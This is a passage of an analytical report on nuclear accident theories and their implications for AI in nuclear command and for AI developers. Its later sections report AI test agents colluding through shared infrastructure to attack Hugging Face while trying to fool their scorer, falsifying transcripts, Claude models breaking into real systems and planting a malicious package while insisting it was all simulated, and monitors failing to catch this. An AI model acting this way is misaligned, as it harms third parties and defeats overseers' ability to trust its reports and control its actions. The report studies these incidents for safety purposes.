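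Survivorship bias also affects the record, because only cases that survived can be studied. Baum and colleagues point out that if a past nuclear war had been large enough, most of the people now studying the record would not exist. Surviving historians are therefore more likely to find no such war in the record than the true risk would suggest.

The size of the bias depends on what share of nuclear wars would leave no historians. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 46 percent. If half of all such wars would have left no historians, a historian alive today would have a 63 percent chance of seeing a clean record. The evidence favoring a 0.1 percent risk over a 1 percent risk then falls from about 2:1 to about 1.5:1. If any nuclear war would have left no historians, a clean record would provide no evidence about the risk. That is unlikely, because many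 possible nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the record is weaker evidence but still useful.

### Two attempts to model the risk

Since researchers can learn so little from the absence of war, some break the path to war into steps. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model in which Hellman did this for a crisis like the one over Cuba. He estimated that events capable of starting such a crisis occur 0.06 times a year and that a third of them become one. He then assumed a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for escalation from that use to full-scale war. Multiplying the steps gives a yearly risk between about 0.02 and 0.5 percent. The historical evidence for the first two steps comes from only three possible starting events, and there is none for the last two.

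In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modeled false alarms between the United States and Russia using a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could produce a failure. An alarm has to pass through all three grades of warning conference before leaders decide whether to fire. The researchers ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain steps.

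In the model, a crisis is more dangerous partly because officers would accept weaker evidence. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for high confidence. Normally, both kinds of sensor would have to indicate an attack, but in a crisis intelligence might already point to one, so a false alarm from either sensor could be enough.

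| Assumption about calm periods | Average yearly risk | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders might fire on a false alarm** | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| **Leaders would fire only in a crisis** | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are so wide that both Tertrais and his opponents could find support in them. Even the averages depend heavily on how the model handles events that have never happened. If something has had *n* opportunities to occur and has not, the method gives it an average chance of 1/(*n* + 2) at the next opportunity. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider firing, the Norwegian rocket, so *n* is 1 and the formula gives a one in three chance that leaders would launch the next time. The formula does not consider how inclined Yeltsin was to fire, which is what the historians dispute. The researchers acknowledge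 that their treatment of leaders' decisions is one of the model's clearest weaknesses.

Other inputs are also doubtful. The model assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures worked much like American ones, but Podvig's research suggests that Soviet leaders would normally have waited for explosions, which would lower the risk. The model's data on American false alarms cover 1977 to 1983 and show either zero or two threat assessment conferences each year, but Colonel Odom had already recorded a third for 1978 by June of that year. A higher count would not raise the estimated risk in proportion, because none of those conferences led to a missile attack conference, and the model would therefore lower the estimated chance that any one of them would.

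Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which passed without a nuclear war and so rule out a yearly risk above about 8 percent. Their average estimates are below that limit, but so is almost any plausible estimate, and they concede that many readers will find this a weak test.

In their 2018 model, Baum and colleagues covered a wider range of routes to war but declined to give a probability. They split the yearly rate of nuclear war into two parts. The first is the rate of threats that might provoke a deliberate first strike, multiplied by the chance that they do. The second is the rate of false beliefs of being under attack, multiplied by the chance that a state retaliates. They also compiled 60 historical incidents. Turning these into a probability would require judging how close each one came to war, and they cite both Lewis and colleagues and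 Tertrais as evidence that experts disagree about that. They calculated a historical rate of one nuclear war in 72 years from World War II, the only one so far, but thought it a poor guide because only one country had nuclear weapons then.

This caution seems right. James Scouras, another analyst of nuclear risk, likewise calls the study of close calls a "necessary, but incomplete and uncertain" guide to the future. A model can still help compare safety measures if its errors affect the options similarly. In the 2013 model, the median yearly risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have longer to recognize a false alarm. Keeping both countries' forces off high alert half the time lowered it only to 0.5 percent. The exact figures are not very reliable, but the finding that extra decision time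 helps more fits what happened in 1995, when a few more minutes of radar tracking showed that the alarm was false.

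## What do the theories imply for AI in nuclear warning and command?

No government has publicly given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and several have promised not to. But by late 2026, military staff were using AI for intelligence analysis and planning, which shape what leaders believe in a crisis. Both theories support keeping AI out of the launch decision, but they differ more about warning. High-reliability theorists could accept AI there if well-trained crews supervised it, while normal accident theorists would expect it to add failures that no crew can foresee.

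### Where militaries use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered AI's spread into neighboring systems "all but certain". The boundary between the two is hard to draw because the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and a much larger number of ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could.

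Nine months later, Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) said that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's plans for AI. It mentions one use inside the nuclear system, protecting networks from cyberattack. The Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* added targeting and decision support to the list of uses that could affect nuclear decisions.

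These accounts are consistent, but they rely on what governments disclose. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI in nuclear command.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made a non-binding agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, this was the first such agreement between the two countries, and it followed months of Chinese reluctance to discuss nuclear arms.

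It is uncertain how far the agreement still guides policy. In March 2025, two months after Biden left office, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at a White House summit in September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while President Trump resisted curbs. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel would be useful in a crisis, but it is not a commitment about nuclear weapons.

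American doctrine covers more than the 2024 agreement does. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Congress included a statement of policy in its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The statement does not list forbidden uses. France and Britain pledged human control in 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) cites the United States, France, Britain and China as examples of states that have promised to keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons.

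The word "informing" matters because a promise that covered only the final decision would still allow AI to produce all the information behind it. Lin imagines a fully automated system that takes in satellite and radar data and gives the president a high-confidence recommendation. The president would still make the decision, but could base it only on the machine's output. Lin prefers the phrase "meaningful human control", although nobody has defined it precisely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that control means much if AI has sped up events so much that leaders must rely on it to keep up.

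### When is AI an independent check?

An AI system can catch a false alert only if it can be right when the rest of the warning system is wrong. Lin argues that an AI system would have missed the error in November 1979, when simulated attack data reached NORAD's live screens. A realistic simulation includes all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system that combined those data would "almost certainly" have reported an attack. It could not have checked them against other information.

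Lin's conclusion depends on where engineers connect the AI. Staff at SAC and the Pentagon caught the error because some sensor data, which showed no launches, reached them directly. An AI system reading NORAD's processed data would have repeated the error, which is a common-mode failure. The same software connected directly to the satellites would have been an independent check and would probably have reported nothing unusual.

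Separate data are not always enough, however. If NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Command all used the same model, an unfamiliar pattern that caused an error at one post could cause the same error at all three. Models from different companies might also share weaknesses. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning algorithms on simulated attacks, because no large set of real ones exists. Two models trained on the same simulations could easily make the same mistake about an event that the simulations left out. An enemy who learned how to deceive one might be able to deceive both.

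AI could also affect a warning judgment through intelligence reports. According to Bruce Blair, NORAD gave these reports the same weight as data from satellites and radars. A mistaken AI-assisted report of enemy preparations could therefore reinforce a false alert from a single sensor, and the officers assessing the alert might not know that AI had contributed to the report. Shanahan wants US leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

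### Could AI make false alerts less dangerous?

Horowitz makes a good case that AI could make nuclear warning safer. Tired or badly trained people make mistakes, and an algorithm might recognize a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. Militaries also want their weapons to work, and the difficulty of validating AI has already slowed its adoption in the US forces. Horowitz worries about too little trust as well as too much, since officers who distrust a good algorithm may believe a false warning that it would have exposed. An algorithm that recognized sunlight reflected from clouds might have prevented the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

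The extra time would be valuable but limited. An instant AI assessment could save at most the three minutes that NORAD's warning team has to judge a missile, and only if officers skipped their own assessment. Faster detection by the sensors is more promising, because officers could start their checks earlier without skipping them.

The main argument against Horowitz's hopeful case is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor a system either alone or with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed its bad advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right.

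Warning officers may be more skeptical than the people in that experiment, because they see so many false signals. But a system with fewer false signals would give them less reason for doubt. Suppose officers now face ten serious false alerts a year and wrongly believe 1 in 1,000 of them. They would be fooled about once a century. If AI reduced the number of false alerts to one a year, but officers came to trust it so much that they believed 1 in 20, they would be fooled about once every 20 years, five times as often. They would be fooled less often than now only if they believed fewer than 1 in 100.

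These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published real ones. The example shows that counting false alerts is a poor way to judge whether AI has made warning safer. Officials would also have to measure how often crews catch the errors that remain. With fewer errors to catch, crews would also get less practice. In 1979 and early 1980, officers held more than 200 missile display conferences a month, which must have taught them much about how their equipment went wrong.

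In Horowitz's model, people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about the right amount as they gain experience. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with only a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence, so training should help. The model is plausible for tools that people use every day and whose mistakes they soon discover. It fits nuclear warning less well, because no officer has seen the system respond to a real attack and serious errors are rare.

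Officials would need about 30 years of operation without a serious false alert to be 95 percent confident that an AI system raises one less than once in ten years. They could save time by replaying old sensor data, but the archives contain few crises and no attacks. A major update to the model might also make much of the earlier testing irrelevant.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

A recent American near miss, known only from anonymous sources, shows how automation bias can work outside a laboratory. It was an intelligence failure and did not involve nuclear command or a missile attack warning.

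During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes what four people told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then wrote up this conclusion, with further help from AI, in the usual format for military intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and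 aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The report may well have been entirely false, but the claim that it almost started a war is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

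The four questions used for earlier incidents give mixed answers:

- **Was the barrier that held designed or lucky?** Someone checked the original intelligence, which is what a good procedure would require. It is unclear whether a rule required the check or somebody simply became suspicious. Accounts also differ about who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst, while Schuler and The Straits Times credit officials.
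- **How many other barriers remained?** There were several before war. The boarding party would probably have found no nuclear components, and Chinese leaders could have chosen to protest rather than fight. But an armed boarding could have caused deaths before anyone learned that the report was wrong.
- **Would the barrier have held in a worse crisis?** This is doubtful. Officials had time to go back to the original intelligence because a ship moves slowly. Officers judging a missile warning have minutes, and during a confrontation with China they would have been readier to believe the report.
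- **Did people report the fault and fix it?** The public learned of it only months later, from unnamed sources. CNN also found that military and intelligence organizations had no single standard for verifying information from AI.

High-reliability theorists can fairly say that a person caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, although their case is weaker because the check came after aircraft had taken off. Normal accident theorists can point out that two ordinary uses of AI combined. The first produced a false finding, and the second put it in a familiar format that apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. NORAD's test messages caused similar trouble in June 1980 because they closely resembled real attack warnings.

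However, the incident was probably not a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense. People have known for years that chatbots make things up, and a rule requiring analysts to check the original sources could have stopped the report early. Perrow and Sagan's later argument about competing priorities fits better. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI, "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give leading models to three million military and civilian staff. There is no evidence that this strategy caused the analyst's mistake, but an organization that adopts tools faster than it writes rules for checking them should expect more such mistakes.

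According to CNN, different parts of the government also use different AI tools under different safety standards. Using different tools makes it less likely that a flaw in one model will mislead everyone at once. But the different standards add no such protection, and they leave an officer who receives a report unable to tell how carefully anyone checked it.

### What each theory advises

Neither Perrow nor the Berkeley researchers wrote rules for AI in nuclear command, but their theories point toward some.

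Machine learning fits Perrow's definition of interactive complexity unusually well. Lin explains that a trained model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and that people generally cannot trace how it gets from an input to a conclusion. Operators would therefore struggle to see why a model had failed or what else the failure might affect. AI also tightens coupling when its output goes into another system without a person in between. Shanahan warns that even a minor error could spread this way once several models work together.

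Normal accident theory therefore implies that engineers should keep AI systems separate, so that the output of one cannot automatically start an alert or become the input of another. It also implies that governments should give leaders more time to decide, for instance by relying less on launch on warning. Lin observes that a country without missiles in silos would have less reason to launch on a mistaken warning, whatever software had produced it. The theory would also imply leaving AI out of some functions altogether, because training cannot prepare crews for combinations of failures that nobody has imagined.

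High-reliability theory focuses more on the people who work with the AI. Crews would learn how the AI fails, practice with a version that gives wrong answers with high confidence, and practice without AI to maintain their own skills. Anyone could report an error without fear of punishment, including an analyst who had trusted a chatbot too much. Even the most junior person on a shift could take the AI out of use.

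That last measure partly addresses the objection that nuclear warning, unlike a carrier landing, has no safe way to stop. Switching off an AI system is much less risky than dismissing the warning, if the crew still has the original sensor data and can read them. Lin also considers AI safer when people can separate it from the rest of the system and carry on without it. Perrow's preference for separate modules leads to the same design.

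The table shows how the advice might apply to particular uses:

| Use of AI | Normal accident theory | High-reliability theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordering or carrying out a launch** | Keep AI out. | Keep AI out, because nobody can learn this task by trial and error. |
| **Combining all sensors into one verdict** | Keep AI out, and leave each sensor's reading visible. | Run it beside human crews for years before anyone relies on it. |
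| **Flagging odd signals from one sensor** | Allow it if the output cannot start an alert automatically. | Allow it if crews can question it and record its mistakes. |
| **Drafting intelligence reports** | Keep drafts out of warning decisions until someone has checked the originals. | Train analysts to doubt the output, and reward those who report errors. |
| **Predicting when parts will fail** | Allow it if maintenance can continue without it. | Use it to gain experience where mistakes do little harm. |

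The theories differ most on whether AI should combine the data from all the sensors into a single verdict. High-reliability theorists might eventually accept such a system, but their own research gives reasons to wait. Paul Schulman applies the high-reliability model only to mature technology and often-repeated work, whereas AI models change every few months and nobody has practiced on a real nuclear attack. Both theories therefore imply that relying on such a system would be unwise for now.

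Horowitz suggests that the choice depends partly on how one explains why the Cold War produced no accidental nuclear war. Those who credit luck should regard adding AI as inherently risky, while those who credit planning and training may find the risk manageable. He recommends better training in either case. This is sensible, but training mainly reduces automation bias and would do little for a crew whose only data had already passed through a faulty system.

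The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes regular "fail-safe reviews", in which independent experts look for ways that nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. It warns in an essay that older reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and that these assumptions may not hold for AI. To be of much use, the reviews would have to cover intelligence tools as well as nuclear command, since a review of command systems alone would have missed the chatbot behind the ship report. Sagan's political argument suggests that officials will resist such reviews, as Colonel Odom resisted a White House study of accidental nuclear war in 1980.

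Countries can take most of these steps without a treaty. That is fortunate, because Lin thinks no country could verify another's promise to limit AI in nuclear command. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running. Horowitz hopes for more modest arrangements, such as an agreement modeled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement to share information about accidents involving autonomous systems.

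### Automated threats

All this advice assumes that governments want to prevent a mistaken launch. A government might instead automate its forces to make its threats more frightening.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. They found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Automation makes the threat more believable because it seems to leave nobody a chance to reconsider.

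A survey cannot show what ministers would do in a real crisis, when they could consult intelligence, allies and advisers. Ministers might also doubt that Russia had given up control. Still, the result identifies a motive that accident theorists have mostly ignored. Lin writes that there has been "no serious proposal" to let a computer decide whether to launch. But Schwartz and Horowitz cite the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs its own version of the Soviet "Dead Hand" to deter an attack.

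Horowitz expects the temptation to automate to be strongest in countries that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike, and mentions Russia, North Korea and Pakistan. Autocratic leaders may also want fewer people involved in a launch because they fear officers might disobey. Telling such governments to add decision time and let junior officers stop a launch would have little effect, since an automated threat works only if people believe nobody can stop it. A false alert in such a system could pass through fewer human checks than the Soviet false alarm of 1983 did.

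## What do the theories imply for other high-stakes AI systems?

The false report about a Chinese ship came from an ordinary chatbot, not from a weapon or a warning system. Researchers have applied both theories to AI outside nuclear command since at least 2016, first to autonomous weapons and more recently to the companies that build AI models.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, fit Perrow's description of interactive complexity well. How tightly they are coupled depends on what people connect them to. Their developers meet some conditions for high reliability but lack an important one, a good understanding of their technology. But they can learn from many small failures, which gives them a large advantage over nuclear commanders.

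### From autonomous weapons to AI companies

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines how weapons that choose their own targets might cause catastrophic accidents. In a Cipher Brief interview, *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre added that normal accidents do not require machine learning. Software that follows fixed rules can also behave in ways no one expected if the system around it is complex and tightly coupled.

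Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, extended the argument to AI in general. Many models reach their outputs in ways people cannot see, and they may act too fast for anyone to stop an error. Maas also worried that people would struggle to learn from near misses in an opaque system, because nobody may know what one looks like. He allowed for two exceptions, neither of which applies on a battlefield. A biased algorithm that advises on prison sentences does harm, but officials act on its advice slowly enough to catch mistakes. In fields such as healthcare and transport, competitors all want safe systems and may share what they learn.

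The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich started from high-reliability theory in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that people and AI must together form a high-reliability organization wherever errors could be catastrophic, and that nobody should use AI where this is impossible. His example was face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events, catching 234 wanted people and receiving 2,451 false alarms. Staff in a control room could check every alarm, but an officer facing an armed suspect could not check one from a body camera. Dietterich's argument makes high-reliability theory a reason to refuse some technologies, which brings it closer to Perrow's advice.

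Dietterich wanted AI systems to monitor their human teams for overconfidence and halt operations when they detected it. Maas's paper gives a reason for caution, because every automatic monitor is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system.

Recent work has concentrated on AI developers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes its central term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. An organization normalizes deviance when it breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes standard practice. Barkett and colleagues trace this process in Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and find the same pressures in AI companies: competition to release products, past success taken as proof of safety, poor communication between departments, and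 weak outside oversight. They acknowledge that the three disasters they chose show how the process works, but not how often it ends in failure. Many organizations with the same pressures may never have had a disaster.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Schulman does, that people usually knew of the danger behind famous disasters and did not act. It adds, much as Leveson does, that better models and higher test scores improve a component without making the whole system safe. In one case it cites, developers concerned about bias built a model to find the sickest patients, but used past spending on care to measure illness. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

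Other researchers try to build high reliability into the software. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that divides a task into parts, has several agents do each part and accepts the answer they agree on. It presents this consensus as a form of "deference to expertise", one of Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles. That reading is doubtful, because on an aircraft carrier one junior sailor who saw a danger could overrule everyone else, whereas in a vote that sailor would lose. Agents built on the same model may also all make the same mistake.

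### Are AI agents complex and tightly coupled?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through shared infrastructure, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them.

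The agents' shared infrastructure connected them in a way nobody had planned, like the oil tank and the engine in Perrow's tanker example. This is what he calls interactive complexity. No tester could examine all 719,400 possible pairs in a group of 1,200 agents, but that would be unnecessary if engineers could completely isolate the agents from one another.

The evidence for tight coupling is weaker. The agents' main message board appeared on 8 July and the attack did not take off until 11 July, so people had more than two days to intervene. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team had observed an agent using an unauthorized message board. Senator Josh Hawley called the decision to continue testing reckless. If staff saw the warning and carried on, normalization of deviance explains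 the delay better than tight coupling does. But once the attack began, hundreds of agents joined within a day, so there was slack early on and very little at the end, as in the Snorre A blowout.

### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, to search its own records. On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Each happened during an exercise in which a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target's computers. The instructions wrongly said that the model had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside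 firm that built the exercises.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognized that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.
- **Claude Mythos 5** kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. It put a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it.
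- **An internal research model** attacked a real target, realized its mistake and stopped.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Historians of near misses such as Petrov's can rarely find out whether another person would have acted differently. Anthropic's researchers could test whether a research model would have acted differently by returning it to an earlier point and running it again. The model continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop was partly luck.

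The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation. The copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly identified it as real about 1 percent of the time during the run. In other reruns, the researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder had just arrived, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three steps since the reminder.

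Anthropic tested a monitor, itself an AI model, that reviews records after a run and would probably have failed for the same reason as the model. It flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when researchers removed the reasoning. The monitor had also accepted the argument that everything was simulated, which makes this a common-mode failure. Removing the reasoning can also hide evidence, because the monitor caught the research model only through its written admission that it had done harm. Using two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, would make the checks more independent.

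### NORAD's mistake in reverse

In November 1979 a simulated attack looked real to officers at NORAD. In Anthropic's tests, real systems looked simulated to AI models. The comparison is this report's own, not Anthropic's:

| | NORAD, November 1979 | Anthropic's tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Link between test and reality** | Engineers tested software on the live warning computer | The exercise had an open internet connection |
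| **Evidence against the mistake** | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Many signs that the systems were real, which the models often explained away |
| **Time until people noticed** | About a minute | About seven months for the earliest case |
| **Main remedy** | A separate test center | Sealed environments, checks before each test and monitors that can stop a run |

In both cases people had relied too much on one barrier between a test and the real world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had depended largely on the configuration of the test environment. The tests were also safety measures, meant to reveal dangerous abilities before a model's release, so they fit Sagan's pattern of a precaution creating a new hazard.

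The largest difference is that disbelief, which was safe for NORAD's officers, was dangerous for the models. Officers knew that nearly all alarms were false, so doubting one was usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean toward thinking they are in a simulation because they train in so many. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 1,000 involves real systems, and that a model sees evidence 100 times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. The chance that the setting is real is then only about 9 percent. But a 9 percent chance of breaking into a stranger's computers is a good reason to stop if the only harm from stopping is failing a test.

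Mythos 5 did not reason this way. When it admitted that it might be doing real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56 percent of cases it again insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

Perrow's supporters can point to the combination of causes in the Opus 4.7 case. The fictional company had a real namesake, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, and its internet connection was open. None of these would have done much harm alone. But simply checking the connection could have prevented all four incidents, so they were not normal accidents in Perrow's strict sense.

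The incidents also complicate the argument that safety is a property of the whole system. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Either a sealed environment or a model that stopped when the evidence changed would have prevented the harm.

### Do AI developers meet the conditions for high reliability?

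La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in high-reliability organizations know almost everything technical about their work. AI developers know far less about theirs. Anthropic examined its training records and could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The evidence on whether safety takes priority over output is mixed. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from, faster than it could check them. It froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Few companies under commercial pressure do this, and high-reliability theorists can fairly count it in Anthropic's favor.

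Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5 supports the opposite conclusion. The company trained one version with exercises that taught it to accept limits, for example by giving up on an impossible task, and another without them. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen before, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic chose it and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. Barkett and colleagues' account fits this decision well, because the company accepted a small decline that looked normal, and nobody had to ignore a rule.

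Outsiders review AI companies, but largely on the companies' terms. OpenAI asked the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their findings. Anthropic could veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it made no redactions. Reviewers can still disagree with a company publicly. METR's reviewers had extensive non-public data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed one of its own warning thresholds. By 9 September 2026,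 before either review of its Risk Report appeared, Anthropic had also agreed to give METR wide access to records and staff for an investigation of the four incidents.

Barkett and colleagues would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of airlines and regulators and publishes its findings in full. Research papers also get little outside checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28 percent.

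Error reporting has improved, though it remains uneven. Anthropic published a record of the Mythos 5 run, corrected its first account and described its approach as a blameless review. But the affected organizations Anthropic first contacted had not noticed the intrusions, so the public would probably not have learned of them if Anthropic had not disclosed them. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a Time report in which an employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The European Union requires companies to report incidents, while the United States has no equivalent federal law, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

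### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Competition makes AI a harder case than nuclear warning. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but NORAD had no commercial competitors that could overtake it while it spent months on repairs. An AI company that pauses may fall behind. Anthropic has called for a verifiable system for coordinating the pace of AI development across the industry, which suggests that it does not expect individual companies' restraint to be enough.

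The technology also changes much faster. Navaie notes that aviation can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because it has long records and well-defined failure modes. AI developers have neither, and each new model makes old records less relevant. Fast change can also speed up repairs. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models took such actions about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real one.

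The best argument high-reliability theorists can make is that AI developers have many chances to learn from failure. Officers have never handled a real nuclear attack, whereas developers see their systems fail constantly, usually without serious harm. Developers can also have better records. NORAD kept none of false data from its computers before June 1980, while Anthropic was able to search about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four. Stopping an AI system is also much safer than stopping a nuclear warning system. Anthropic's new monitor can end a test and alert a person, much as a sailor on an aircraft carrier can halt a landing, although stopping would do far more harm once a hospital or a power grid depended on the system.

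Normal accident theorists can answer that this learning depends on records the agents may alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small and meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. NORAD's faulty chip did not alter any logs. Small failures also prepare developers only for large ones with similar causes. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behavior in its models, but its pre-release tests did not reveal how far Mythos 5 would go.
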